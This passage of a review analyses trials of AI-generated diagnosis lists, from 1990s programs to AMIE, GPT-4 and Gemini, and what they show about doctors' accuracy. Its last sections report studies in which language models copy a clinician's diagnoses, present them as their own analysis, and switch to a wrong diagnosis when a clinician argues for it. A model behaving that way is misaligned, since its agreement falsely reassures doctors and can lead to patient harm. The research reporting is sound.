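Newer tools don't obviously produce better lists. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes a French platform for common skin diseases with a top-three accuracy of 90%, and a consumer app, Aysa, that had the right answer among its first three for 86.1% of cases in an Indian test of 12 categories of disease. For malignant tumours, however, Aysa's highest sensitivity was only 10%. The tests used different patients and diseases, so their results can't be used to rank the tools, but a high overall top-three accuracy can hide poor results on the diseases that matter most.

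It is also unclear how a list of five affects patients with darker skin. Escalé-Besa and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, including the one by Jain and colleagues. Only eight described the patients' skin types, and few patients in those eight had the darkest skin.

### Starting from the doctor's list or the AI's

A reader who puts these experiments next to the skin cancer one could easily conclude that longer displays work better:

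| Experiment and group | What the AI showed | Clinicians alone | With AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues, all raters | Seven probabilities | 63.6% | 77.0% | 77.7% | 95% |
| Jain and colleagues, physicians | Up to five diagnoses | 48% | 58% | 66%, on earlier cases | 56% |
| Groh and colleagues, dermatologists | One diagnosis | 27% | 36% | 57% | 30% |
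| Groh and colleagues, primary-care physicians | One diagnosis | 13% | 22% | 57% | 20% |

The last column is the clinicians' gain divided by the gap between their unaided score and the AI's. It rises with the number of diagnoses on the screen, but too much else differs between rows for this to be evidence about the format. The skin cancer raters chose from the same seven diseases as the AI, while the doctors with one suggestion had to consider any disease. The teledermatology cases came with clinical information that the single photographs lacked. The last two rows also depend on the button order, so a different screen could have moved them up the table with the same AI and the same single suggestion.

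The more useful difference is whose list comes first. A doctor who writes her own list has considered several diseases before the AI can influence her, and the AI then fills a gap in it. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, wrong advice rarely led doctors to give up a correct first diagnosis. When the AI supplies the list, the doctor starts from its suggestions, without the diseases it left out. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's five diagnoses often gave its first one when it was wrong, though that experiment had few cases and differed in other ways.

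The "add" button lets a doctor place an AI suggestion below the top of her own list, which limits the harm from bad suggestions but also the benefit from good ones. Among the primary-care physicians, about 21 of every 30 correct suggestions added to the list did not reach the top. Any design that makes it easy to accept advice without acting on it will probably produce long, accurate lists but improve the first entry much less.

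The two approaches could be combined by having a doctor write her own list and then showing her the AI's five diagnoses, with the ones she had missed marked. That would keep her first attempt independent and offer her more than one missing diagnosis. But it would also give her as many as five more entries to check, most of them wrong. None of these experiments tested this combination.

Whether a lower place on the list is good enough depends on what the doctor does next. If a primary-care physician adds cutaneous T-cell lymphoma as her second diagnosis, the suggestion helps if she therefore orders a biopsy, even though her top-1 accuracy hasn't changed, but not if she prescribes a steroid cream for eczema. Groh and colleagues asked doctors about biopsies and referrals. Dermatologists wanted a biopsy for 28% of photographs, and primary-care physicians wanted one for 7% and a dermatologist's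 opinion for 28%. However, the doctors answered these questions before they saw the AI's suggestion, so we can't tell from their answers whether an added diagnosis would have changed the patient's care.

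## Trials of diagnosis lists in general medicine before language models

Doctors in general medicine work mainly from what patients tell them. Programs were turning patients' histories into lists of diagnoses decades before the skin classifiers were built. Researchers tested these programs by comparing the answers of doctors who had a list with those of doctors who had none, or with the same doctors' earlier answers. No group in these trials saw a single suggestion, but the trials give evidence on how often a list must contain the right diagnosis to be worth showing, and how late in a consultation a doctor will still take notice of it.

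### The early list programs

The computer programs Quick Medical Reference (QMR) and Iliad covered most of internal medicine in the 1980s and 1990s. A doctor entered the patient's findings, and the program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Iliad covered 920 diseases and estimated the probability of each diagnosis on its list. QMR covered 623 diseases and rated the link between each finding and each disease on five-point scales.

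Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested both programs with 216 internists, residents and final-year medical students at three US academic centres. Each participant worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients, wrote an ordered list of diagnoses, consulted one of the programs and wrote the list again. The right diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% after it.

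Participants gained the correct diagnosis after the consultation in 232 cases and lost it in 117, which gives the net gain of 115. They therefore lost about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. The study had no group that reconsidered the cases without a program, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

The older programs were also slow, with consultations taking 22 to 240 minutes on average, according to *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021). Isabel, a newer web tool, needs only a few symptoms in ordinary words and takes a minute and a half to three minutes. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, an experiment with 76 clinicians and students, participants added at least one clinically important diagnosis after consulting Isabel in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%). No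 participant deleted a clinically significant diagnosis, but in 44 episodes a participant dropped an important test.

### Ten diagnoses or none

None of these experiments measured what doctors do when a list omits the right diagnosis. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, by Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), the list omitted the right diagnosis in half of the cases.

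The study's 16 vignettes came from a Japanese hospital where patients answer a program's questions before they see a doctor. The program turns the answers into a medical history and lists ten possible diagnoses. The hospital had admitted all the patients within 24 hours. The researchers picked eight cases in which the list contained the reference diagnosis and eight in which it did not. Some of the omissions are surprising. For example, the list for a 73-year-old woman with fever and a cough left out pneumonia, which was the correct diagnosis.

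Twenty-two physicians were randomly assigned to read the vignettes with or without the lists. Each had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

| Vignettes | With the list | Without the list | Difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List contained the reference diagnosis | 74 of 88 (84.1%) | 64 of 88 (72.7%) | +11.4 points | 0.10 |
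| List omitted it | 27 of 88 (30.7%) | 34 of 88 (38.6%) | −8.0 points | 0.34 |
| All | 101 of 176 (57.4%) | 99 of 176 (56.3%) | +1.1 points | 0.91 |

Doctors with the list did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had planned for a gain of 15 points. The interval around the overall result runs from a loss of 9.8 points to a gain of 12.1, so the list could have been moderately useful or moderately harmful.

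The counts for doctors without the list are also off by one, since 64 and 34 make 98, not 99. The article gives 139 correct answers for the two groups combined on the vignettes with good lists, and subtracting the 74 from doctors with the list leaves 65. The 64 is therefore probably a slip, and the gain from a good list was closer to 10 points than 11.

Harada and colleagues found that doctors' odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high on vignettes where the AI's list was right, and took this as a sign that doctors' accuracy depends on the AI's. But the figure pools both groups, and the pattern was almost the same among doctors who never saw a list. They were correct 72.7% of the time on vignettes where the AI's list was right and 38.6% where it was wrong. More likely, some cases were easier for everybody or came with better histories. That makes the lists less useful, because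 the AI tended to have the answer in the cases where doctors needed it least.

The researchers also suggest that the quality of the AI-written history may matter more than the list. Their trial can't show this, because both groups read the same histories.

### Errors of omission and commission

On the vignettes with good lists, doctors who had the list made omission errors in 14 of their 88 answers (15.9%). Doctors without the list missed the same diagnoses 23 or 24 times. The list therefore appears to have prevented nine or ten misses, and the 15.9% represents the omissions that remained, not harm caused by using the AI.

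Harada and colleagues counted a commission error only when every diagnosis the doctor wrote was wrong and was on the list. That happened in 26 of 176 answers (14.8%). A second analysis by Harada and colleagues found that doctors often write down diagnoses that are on a list they have never seen, so the list did not cause all of these errors.

Interns had the highest rate of commission errors (25.0% of their answers), followed by residents (12.5%) and attending physicians (9.4%). Interns also had the largest apparent gain in accuracy, from 37.5% without the list to 47.9% with it. Both findings fit the idea that beginners accept more of a machine's suggestions, whether right or wrong, but the intern data came from just three interns with the list and two without.

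Doctors who said they trusted the AI made commission errors more often than those who didn't (19.8% against 8.8%). The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for sex and experience.

### How often the list must contain the answer

The two halves of the experiment allow a rough calculation that few other studies permit. In the half with good lists, the doctors who saw them gave 10 more correct answers out of 88. In the half with bad lists, they gave 7 fewer. If a list contains the right diagnosis in a share c of cases, gains and losses cancel when

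c × 10 = (1 − c) × 7

which gives c = 7/17, or about 41%. With the corrected count, the gain is 9 answers and the break-even share is 7/16, or about 44%. A list that is right less often than that would leave these doctors worse off than no list at all. One that is right in 80% of cases would gain them between six and eight points.

This break-even share differs from the break-even adoption rate in the worked example, which compared a list with a single suggestion. It is also very uncertain, because either of the two differences could be zero. Any list is worth having if bad lists do no harm, and no list is worth having if good lists don't help. The trial's strict two-minute limit may also matter, because a doctor who spends part of that time reading ten diagnoses has less time to think about the patient.

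Still, the accuracy of tools from that period was close enough to 41% for the question to matter in practice. In *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*, Isabel and a rival program found the experts' diagnosis in about half of the test cases. Harada, Tomiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators*, call low accuracy a major concern with history-taking programs like the one used in the trial.

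Doctors did worse with bad lists, which is consistent with the findings on pruned fault-tree diagrams, though seven answers are weak support. No one tested whether a single wrong suggestion would have hurt the doctors' performance more or less than a bad list did.

### A list before the first question

British researchers led by Olga Kostopoulou studied a different problem, the timing of the advice. Doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these early ideas guide what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A program that waits for the doctor to finish and type in her findings gives its advice after this step, which is the most important one.

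Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, randomized 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England to an early list, a late list or no list. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The cases were easy to misdiagnose because a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient's ovarian cancer could be mistaken for irritable bowel syndrome.

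The GP read a short introduction on screen and then asked any questions she wanted by phone. For each question, a researcher picked the matching answer, which appeared on the GP's screen. When she was ready, she entered a single diagnosis and a plan.

- GPs with early support saw a list of possible diagnoses before they asked anything. It stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds, and they could call it back at any time.
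- GPs with late support entered their diagnosis and plan, and then saw the diagnoses that their own questions had not yet ruled out. They could ask more questions and change their minds.

| Group | Correct diagnoses (95% interval) | Odds ratio against no list (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 63% (60 to 67) | |
| Early list | 69% (66 to 73) | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| Late list | 65% (62 to 70) | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

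With the early list, GPs correctly diagnosed six more patients in every 100, about one in six of those they would otherwise have misdiagnosed. GPs with the early list did not take detectably longer or ask more questions. The early list had a larger effect in a Greek replication with 150 family physicians (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015, *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*), with an odds ratio of 1.67 (1.21 to 2.31).

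There is therefore fairly good evidence that an early list helps, but weaker evidence that it helps more than a late one. The odds ratios compare each list with no list, and the early and late groups in the British trial were only four points apart, with overlapping intervals. The stronger sign that timing matters is that doctors in both countries who saw the list late rarely changed their initial diagnosis.

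The lists were also better than a real program's would be. Kostopoulou and colleagues started from the output of DXplain, another of the older programs, and had two GPs check it. The resulting lists averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the right one, so the trial could not measure the harm from lists that omit it. The researchers showed the entries in random order because they feared that doctors would ignore those at the bottom of a ranked list, which meant GPs had no top entry to copy. GPs who had just read the right diagnosis still gave another one 31% of the time. Harada's doctors missed 15.9% of diagnoses when the list included the right one, but they could give three answers for each patient.

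### The same idea with actors

In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues built the early list into a commercial patient-record system. When the GP typed in the reason for the visit, the software showed 16 to 22 diagnoses, grouped as common, uncommon or rare. It reordered the list as the GP entered symptoms.

Thirty-four London GPs each saw six actors playing patients with their usual software and, on another day, six others with the list.

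| Measure | Usual software | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis correct | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere in the GP's answer | 58.8% | 67.6% |
| Appropriate management | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Certainty, out of 10 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Symptoms and signs recorded | 1.6 | 12.4 |
| Consultation length | 13.7 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

The gain in correct main diagnoses was about as large as the gain on the looser measure, so GPs were putting the right diagnosis first, not just adding it. By contrast, when Groh and colleagues tested suggestions for skin diseases, doctors left most of the correct suggestions they accepted below first place.

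The list session always came second, however. The researchers looked for a practice effect by checking whether GPs improved from one patient to the next within a session. They found no significant trend and concluded that the list alone explained the gain. That conclusion is too confident, because the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by about 10% per patient in the session without the list and 13% in the session with it, and neither interval excludes a real trend. A 10% rise per patient, carried over the six patients that separate the sessions, would multiply the odds by about 1.8, more than the 1.41-fold gain with the list. The GPs also recorded seven times as many findings with the new software, and recording them as they went may itself have helped.

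The GPs were slightly more certain of their diagnoses with the list, although Kostopoulou and colleagues think an early list might work by disrupting first impressions and making doctors more cautious. A doctor who finds her first idea among 20 others may well take that as confirmation.

### Isabel, early or late

Sibbald and colleagues tested timing with 190 medical students, residents and practising physicians in Canada and got a seemingly opposite result. They used the eight easiest and eight hardest cases from the 1999 experiment with Iliad and QMR. Participants first listed possible diagnoses based on the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The early group then used Isabel before reading the rest of the case, while the late group used it after reading the whole case. Participants revised their lists after each step.

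| Step | Early group: right diagnosis on list | Late group: right diagnosis on list |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | 12% | 11% |
| Next step | 19% (after Isabel) | 21% (after the full case) |
| Last step | 25% (after the full case) | 30% (after Isabel) |

The late group scored five points higher (95% interval 1 to 8), even though its lists were shorter, averaging 6.2 diagnoses against 7.1. In their registry entry, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, the researchers predicted that improvements would be most marked with early use, but in the article their hypothesis is that late use would give better accuracy.

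Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the late group's nine-point rise at the last step is an upper limit on Isabel's effect, because nobody revised a list at that point without it. The table offers a cleaner comparison for early use, between the two groups just after they had read the full case, when only the early group had used Isabel. The early group scored 25% and the late group 21%. Nearly all of that difference came from students, who scored 24% with early Isabel and 13% without. Residents scored 27% and 25%, and practising physicians scored 25% either way.

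An early list from Isabel seems to have done little for experienced doctors once they knew the whole case, whereas Kostopoulou's lists helped GPs, and the researchers detected no effect of experience. The quality of the lists may explain part of this difference, since Kostopoulou's always contained the diagnosis, while Isabel's early lists depended on a complaint and whatever else the participant typed in, and could easily have missed it.

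### Why a late list may go unconsidered

In the British and Greek trials, doctors had already committed to one diagnosis and a plan when they saw the late list, so it could help only if they gave these up. Sibbald's participants also saw the list late, but they were still writing their own list of diagnoses, which had no length limit, so they could accept a suggestion by adding a line. Sibbald and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the results differed.

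If that is right, the timing of the advice matters less than whether the doctor still regards the diagnosis as open. In the earlier formula, her chance of adopting a correct diagnosis from rank r falls at every rank once she has settled on another. Late advice has a second disadvantage in a real consultation, where the doctor decides what to ask. Once she has thought of bronchitis, she may never ask the question that would point to asthma, and a program that works from her notes will lack the answer too. This problem doesn't arise with written cases, since everyone reads the same complete history. An early list could prompt the missing question, although the British trial found no difference in how many questions GPs asked and did not establish which ones the list prompted.

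The usual late support also depends on the doctor asking for it. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial in paediatric clinics in which junior doctors sought and read Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time. Doctors also don't reliably know when they need help. If a list appears when the GP types "chest pain", the GP doesn't have to decide whether to ask, but the list shows about 20 diagnoses for every patient with chest pain, even when the diagnosis is obvious.

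## Language-model lists and the doctor's final list

Unlike the older programs, a language model can read a whole case description and answer questions about it. In most experiments with these models, doctors write a ranked list of diagnoses, see the model's list and then revise their own. Researchers check whether the correct diagnosis is on the doctor's final list and, in some experiments, whether it is first. Researchers did not randomly assign doctors to see a single suggestion in any of these experiments, so the experiments compare a list with no help or with ordinary reference tools.

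### Difficult cases, with a search engine or a language model

McDuff and colleagues used 302 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which an expert works through a real patient's puzzling illness. Two internists with similar experience, from a group of 20 in the US, worked on each case. Each listed three to ten diagnoses without help and then revised the list. Both could use web search and the usual medical references for the revision, and one, chosen at random, could also use the researchers' language model, AMIE.

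| | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis among up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Doctors using AMIE listed the correct diagnosis about seven percentage points more often than doctors using a search engine, but they ranked it first only slightly more often, by less than one percentage point. Both groups spent about seven minutes revising each list.

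AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first more often than the doctors who used it did. Its first entry alone could therefore have produced all of their improvement in ranking the right diagnosis first, as with the seven probabilities for skin cancer.

The researchers also counted how often the correct diagnosis entered or left a doctor's list. The counts before and after help in this table are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

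| Lists with the correct diagnosis (of 302) | Search | AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Before help | 109 | 94 |
| Gained it | 37 | 73 |
| Lost it | 12 | 11 |
| After help | 134 | 156 |

Doctors added the correct diagnosis to twice as many lists with AMIE as with search, and dropped it about equally often with either tool. With AMIE, they dropped one correct diagnosis for every six or seven they added, compared with one for every two with the list programs of the 1990s.

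By chance, the doctors who went on to use AMIE started at about 31%, roughly five points below the search group. The article's abstract compares the AMIE group's final 51.7% with 36.1% for doctors without AMIE, but 36.1% is the search group's starting score. The AMIE group finished 7 points ahead of the search group and improved by 12 points more, so AMIE's true advantage over search is probably between 7 and 12 points.

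Longer lists and overlap with training data also seem to be weak explanations for AMIE's advantage. Doctors' lists averaged only about two-thirds of a diagnosis longer with AMIE than with search. AMIE may have been trained on some of the published cases, but on the 56 that did not overlap with its training text, doctors with AMIE still listed the right diagnosis 52.3% of the time, compared with 46.2% for doctors with search.

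### Why AMIE alone did better than the doctors who used it

A doctor could have matched AMIE's 59.1% by submitting its ten diagnoses unchanged. The doctors who used it scored 7.4 points lower, so they must have left out some correct diagnoses that AMIE could have given them.

The doctors probably took up roughly 60% to 88% of the correct diagnoses that they had missed and AMIE had listed. Before getting help, the AMIE group had missed the diagnosis in 208 of 302 cases, and with help they gained 73. AMIE's own lists contained the diagnosis in 177 cases. Even if those included all 94 that the doctors had already found, AMIE had listed it in at least 83 of the cases they had missed, and 73 is 88% of 83. If AMIE did as well on the missed cases as on the others, it had listed the diagnosis in about 122 of them, which lowers the share to 60%. AMIE probably did somewhat worse on the missed cases,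 since a case that is hard for doctors is often hard for a model too, so the real share is probably between the two.

One weakness of this estimate is that the doctors may not have seen some of the correct diagnoses in the scored lists. McDuff and colleagues scored AMIE alone on lists from a prompt that asked for ten varied diagnoses. The doctors chatted with it, starting from a suggested question that asked for the ten most likely diagnoses "and why".

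The researchers think part of the gap came from doctors filtering out suggestions they thought wrong or irrelevant. Filtering could spare patients some tests even if it lowers top-10 accuracy. But specialists rated the doctors' lists as less appropriate than AMIE's, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 4.34, and we would expect the opposite if the doctors had mainly removed bad suggestions. This is only moderate evidence against filtering, because the specialists rated each list against one they had written themselves, which may favour a complete list over a short one.

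Anchoring seems a better explanation. The doctors had committed to a list before they saw AMIE's, and McDuff and colleagues report that they tended to stick to it. Lack of room can't have been the reason in most cases, because the typical unaided list had six entries and the limit was ten. A doctor could usually have added four more without lowering her score.

The length of AMIE's lists doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers cut them to the length of the doctors' lists, AMIE still scored 59.4%.

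AMIE was also working with less information. The doctors saw the scans and tables of test results, while it had only the text.

Newer models would probably widen the accuracy gap between models and doctors if doctors accepted their suggestions no more readily. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* reports that, on 61 cases from the same journal series, GPT-5 alone included the correct diagnosis 75.5% to 82.5% of the time, depending on how much it reasoned before answering.

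### Eye disease, where doctors and the model started level

AMIE was much better than the internists at these puzzles, so copying it would have helped them. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version with doctors who were as accurate as it was. Five ophthalmologists wrote 100 cases of the kind a general eye doctor should recognise. Nine others, from residents to consultants, diagnosed the cases, with three doctors assigned to each.

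Each doctor wrote up to three diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment, then read AMIE's answer and could revise both. The answer listed possible diagnoses with AMIE's confidence in each and evidence for and against it, named the most likely one, and recommended tests and treatment. Doctors could use it as a list or as a single suggestion, so the results can't be credited to the list alone.

Before seeing AMIE's answer, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first 83.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for AMIE. The next table shows where the correct diagnosis ranked in their 300 lists, calculated from the published accuracy scores.

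| Place of the correct diagnosis | Before AMIE | After AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| First | 251 | 262 |
| Second | 16 | 18 |
| Third | 7 | 6 |
| Not listed | 26 | 14 |

The eye doctors' first diagnosis was right 87.3% of the time after they read AMIE's answer, about four points better than either they or AMIE had managed alone. With AI help, clinicians in the skin cancer experiments mostly matched the AI, and the internists did worse than it. To beat both scores, the eye doctors must have made different mistakes from AMIE and recognised at least some of its errors. AMIE's first diagnosis was right for every neuro-ophthalmology case but for only two of the four tumour cases.

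Sevgi and colleagues conclude that AMIE helped doctors re-rank their diagnoses. The counts also fit a simpler explanation, that doctors put diagnoses they had missed straight at the top. The number of correct diagnoses missing from the list fell by 12 and the number in first place rose by 11, while the number in second or third place hardly changed. These totals can't distinguish that explanation from doctors moving a lower entry up and adding a new one below it.

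The improvement is small and could have other causes. Doctors revised 97 of their 300 lists, for a net gain of 11 correct first diagnoses. Some of those 11 may have come from a second look at the case, because the experiment had no group that reviewed cases again without AI help. Residents' accuracy went from 90% to 89%, although residents usually gain most from AI help, while fellows rose from 78% to 86% and consultants from 83% to 87%. The researchers suggest that fellows and consultants benefit more on cases outside their narrow subspecialties. With only three doctors at each level, one unusual doctor could have produced this pattern.

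The three doctors who saw each case agreed on the first diagnosis in 66% of cases before reading AMIE's answer and in 77% afterwards. If agreement here means that all three were right, the 49 wrong first diagnoses before AMIE were spread over 34 cases, and the 38 afterwards over 23. Errors became rarer, but the average number of doctors who were wrong in each case with an error rose from about 1.4 to 1.7. A patient who seeks a second opinion is therefore less likely to have such an error caught if the second doctor has read the same AI text.

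The doctors also complained that AMIE's lists included too much. One admitted to doubting their own judgement whenever the AI's answer seemed inappropriate.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs many of the researchers.

### Lists that depend on the radiologist's description

AMIE read the same case histories as the doctors. In several radiology studies, the doctor instead described the scan in words, and the model suggested diagnoses from that description. A mistake in the description can therefore lead to mistakes in the model's list.

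Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Assisted Brain MRI Differential Diagnosis*, studied six radiology residents with less than six months of experience in brain imaging. Each resident diagnosed 20 difficult MRI scans, half with ordinary web search and half with Perplexity, a search tool that ran on GPT-4. They could list up to three ranked diagnoses per scan. The correct diagnosis was on 38 of 59 lists with Perplexity and 25 of 59 with web search.

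The residents took about eight minutes per scan with either tool and were no more confident with Perplexity. Many lost time on misleading answers caused by their own prompts. One resident wrote that a malformed cluster of blood vessels inside the brain was "extra-axial", meaning outside the brain tissue. Another called a tumour "juxtacortical" (next to the brain's outer layer), a word that Perplexity strongly associated with multiple sclerosis. A third left out the patient's age.

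Some of the same researchers then tested whether experienced readers write better descriptions. The team, led by Severin Schramm at the Technical University of Munich, published the results in *Radiology* in May 2026. Twelve readers each described 40 brain scans and gave their top three diagnoses. They then saw GPT-4.1's suggestions, which it had based on their own descriptions, and revised their answers. The researchers also gave the descriptions to two other models. AuntMinnieEurope reports the top-three accuracy:

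| Readers | Without help | Three models, from the readers' descriptions | Readers with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 63.2% to 67.1% | 62.6% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 71.8% to 77.6% | 74.4% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 78.8% to 83.8% | 87.5% |

The neurology and neurosurgery residents gained 19.4 points. The neuroradiologists gained 4.4, which is small enough to be chance. The models produced their best lists from descriptions written by neuroradiologists, but the neuroradiologists were already about as accurate as the models. The residents got worse lists but gained more because those lists were still far better than their own answers. With the lists, the residents became about as accurate as the models.

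One scan showed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare viral infection of the brain. GPT-4.1 suggested it from the descriptions of both a neurosurgery resident and a neuroradiologist, but only the resident benefited. According to *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox*, more readers rejected correct suggestions than gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Wrong suggestions seem to have done limited damage, as they did when Groh and colleagues let doctors add a suggestion to their own lists.

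These are top-three scores, which a reader can raise by copying all of the model's suggestions. ReachMD's *Examining LLM Assistance in Brain Tumor MRI Interpretation* (2026) reports top-three and first-diagnosis accuracy separately for 127 brain tumours. With language-model lists, three trainees raised their top-three accuracy from 62.5% to 81.1% and their first-diagnosis accuracy from 48.0% to 58.8%, so the list again improved more than the first diagnosis. Each case was a single slide of selected images, much less than a radiologist would normally see.

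Experienced chest radiologists also did not improve significantly with help from Gemini 3.0 Pro in a 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, according to Omnicuris. Ten readers, half of them residents, chose a main diagnosis for each of 93 complex cases and described the key findings. Gemini ranked five possible diagnoses from the text alone. OC Academy's *Can AI Outperform Human Radiologists in Diagnostic Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemini was 67.3% accurate with the experienced radiologists' descriptions and 60.4% accurate with the residents'. It reached only 52.7% when given the images themselves.

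Here Gemini seems to have been good at reasoning from findings but worse at detecting them, so even a resident's description was more useful to it than the raw images. However, a list based on a doctor's description can't alert her to something she overlooked on the scan, such as a small nodule, because her description won't mention it.

### When the model has seen the doctor's diagnosis

Resident physicians and five language models exchanged lists of possible diagnoses for 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The residents wrote their own lists, then revised them after seeing the ranked list from OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the five models. Their accuracy rose and their lists grew slightly, but the correct diagnosis usually stayed at about the same position. Because that position can be measured only on lists that contain the correct diagnosis, this suggests that the correct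 diagnoses residents added from o1 ranked about as high as the ones they had already found, rather than all going at the bottom.

The models also received the doctors' lists. Pooled lists from several doctors made the models more accurate, but a single doctor's list sometimes helped and sometimes made them less accurate. One likely reason is that pooling cancels out some individual mistakes, while a model given only one list may repeat that doctor's mistakes.

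*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 preprint, measures how much a model's answer changes when it is given the doctor's reasoning. The researchers ran 21 versions of eight models on the 61 journal cases. Each model first listed diagnoses from the case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis.

When models were given an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis, the share of runs in which they included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. They also included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain may come from better reasoning, but a model could also achieve it by copying the answer from the expert's list.

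A list that lacked the correct diagnosis lowered accuracy by an average of 5.4 points, and the size of the loss varied greatly between models:

| Model | Change after a list without the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points |
| GPT-5, without extra reasoning | −10.4 points |
| GPT-5, with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 points |

Newer models that reason for longer are therefore less easily misled, though most of the 21 versions still did significantly worse.

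The doctor's influence on the model matters because she is likely to treat its agreement as confirmation. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 60% of the time and, when wrong, each picks at random from the same five wrong diagnoses. If they work independently, they agree on the right diagnosis in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and on the same wrong one in 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/5 = 3.2%. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the doctor is right from 60% to 36 / (36 + 3.2), or 92%.

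Now suppose the AI sees the doctor's answer and copies it half of the time.

| How the AI reaches its answer | Chance that a shared diagnosis is right |
|---|---|
| From the case alone | 92% |
| Copies the doctor half of the time | 69% |
| Always copies the doctor | 60% |

An AI that always copies the doctor's diagnosis leaves her accuracy unchanged at 60%. She can't tell from the screen which row of the table applies to her, because the AI may present her own idea as its own analysis. In separate data from real clinicians working with GPT-4o, the share of cases where the clinician's and GPT-4o's lists had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4% once GPT-4o had seen the clinician's list.

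Independence also makes it worthwhile to combine doctors and models, because a model can't correct a doctor's mistakes if it has adopted them. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that AI makes different mistakes from humans and that the two together give the most accurate diagnoses.

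Arguing with the model makes its agreement even harder to interpret. In the preprint, GPT-4o always switched when it had the wrong diagnosis and a simulated clinician argued for the right one. It also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. A doctor who persuades GPT-4o therefore learns almost nothing about whether she is right. GPT-5 with extra reasoning switched to the wrong diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it switched to the right one only 26% to 28% of the time, so a doctor who fails to persuade it may still be right.

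The researchers suggest asking models that conform easily for their own list before telling them anything about the doctor's. They also found that adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost when given a misleading list, without reducing the benefit of a good one.

A doctor who asks the model first can give it only the facts of the case, write her own list before reading its answer, and then compare the two. Sevgi and colleagues' experiment worked this way, and so did the first part of McDuff and colleagues' study, although some internists in that study noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards a wrong diagnosis. Radiologists who describe a scan for a model can leave out their diagnosis, but the description will still reflect what they noticed and what they missed.

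### What a trial of open chat access can show

In the best-known trial of a language model in diagnosis, Ethan Goh and colleagues in 2024 randomized 50 physicians to work through complex written cases using their usual references, either alone or with GPT-4. Doctors in the GPT-4 group could ask it whatever they liked in a chat window. Expert raters scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with an adjusted difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

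The trial is good evidence that access to GPT-4 alone helped these doctors little, but it can't show whether a list or a single diagnosis works better. The researchers gave one group access and let the doctors choose what to ask. A doctor might have asked for ten possible diagnoses, for the most likely one, or only whether a blood result fitted lupus, and the group's average combines all these uses.

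Sorting the saved chats by the kind of answer each doctor received wouldn't solve this. Doctors probably asked for lists more often on cases that puzzled them, and they might have scored badly on those cases with any kind of help. Lists could then look harmful just because doctors used them for harder cases.

The trial did not test what caused the large gap between the doctors and GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have written ineffective prompts, anchored on their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. If the prompts were the problem, a tool that automatically shows a good list could help a lot. But a longer list might not help doctors who saw the right answer and dismissed it.

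McDuff and colleagues came closer to testing a fixed format, because their suggested first question asked for ten diagnoses. But the doctors asked AMIE about three questions per case on average, and its later answers could have been lists, single diagnoses or arguments. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment saw only their assigned format and could not ask GPT-4 anything.

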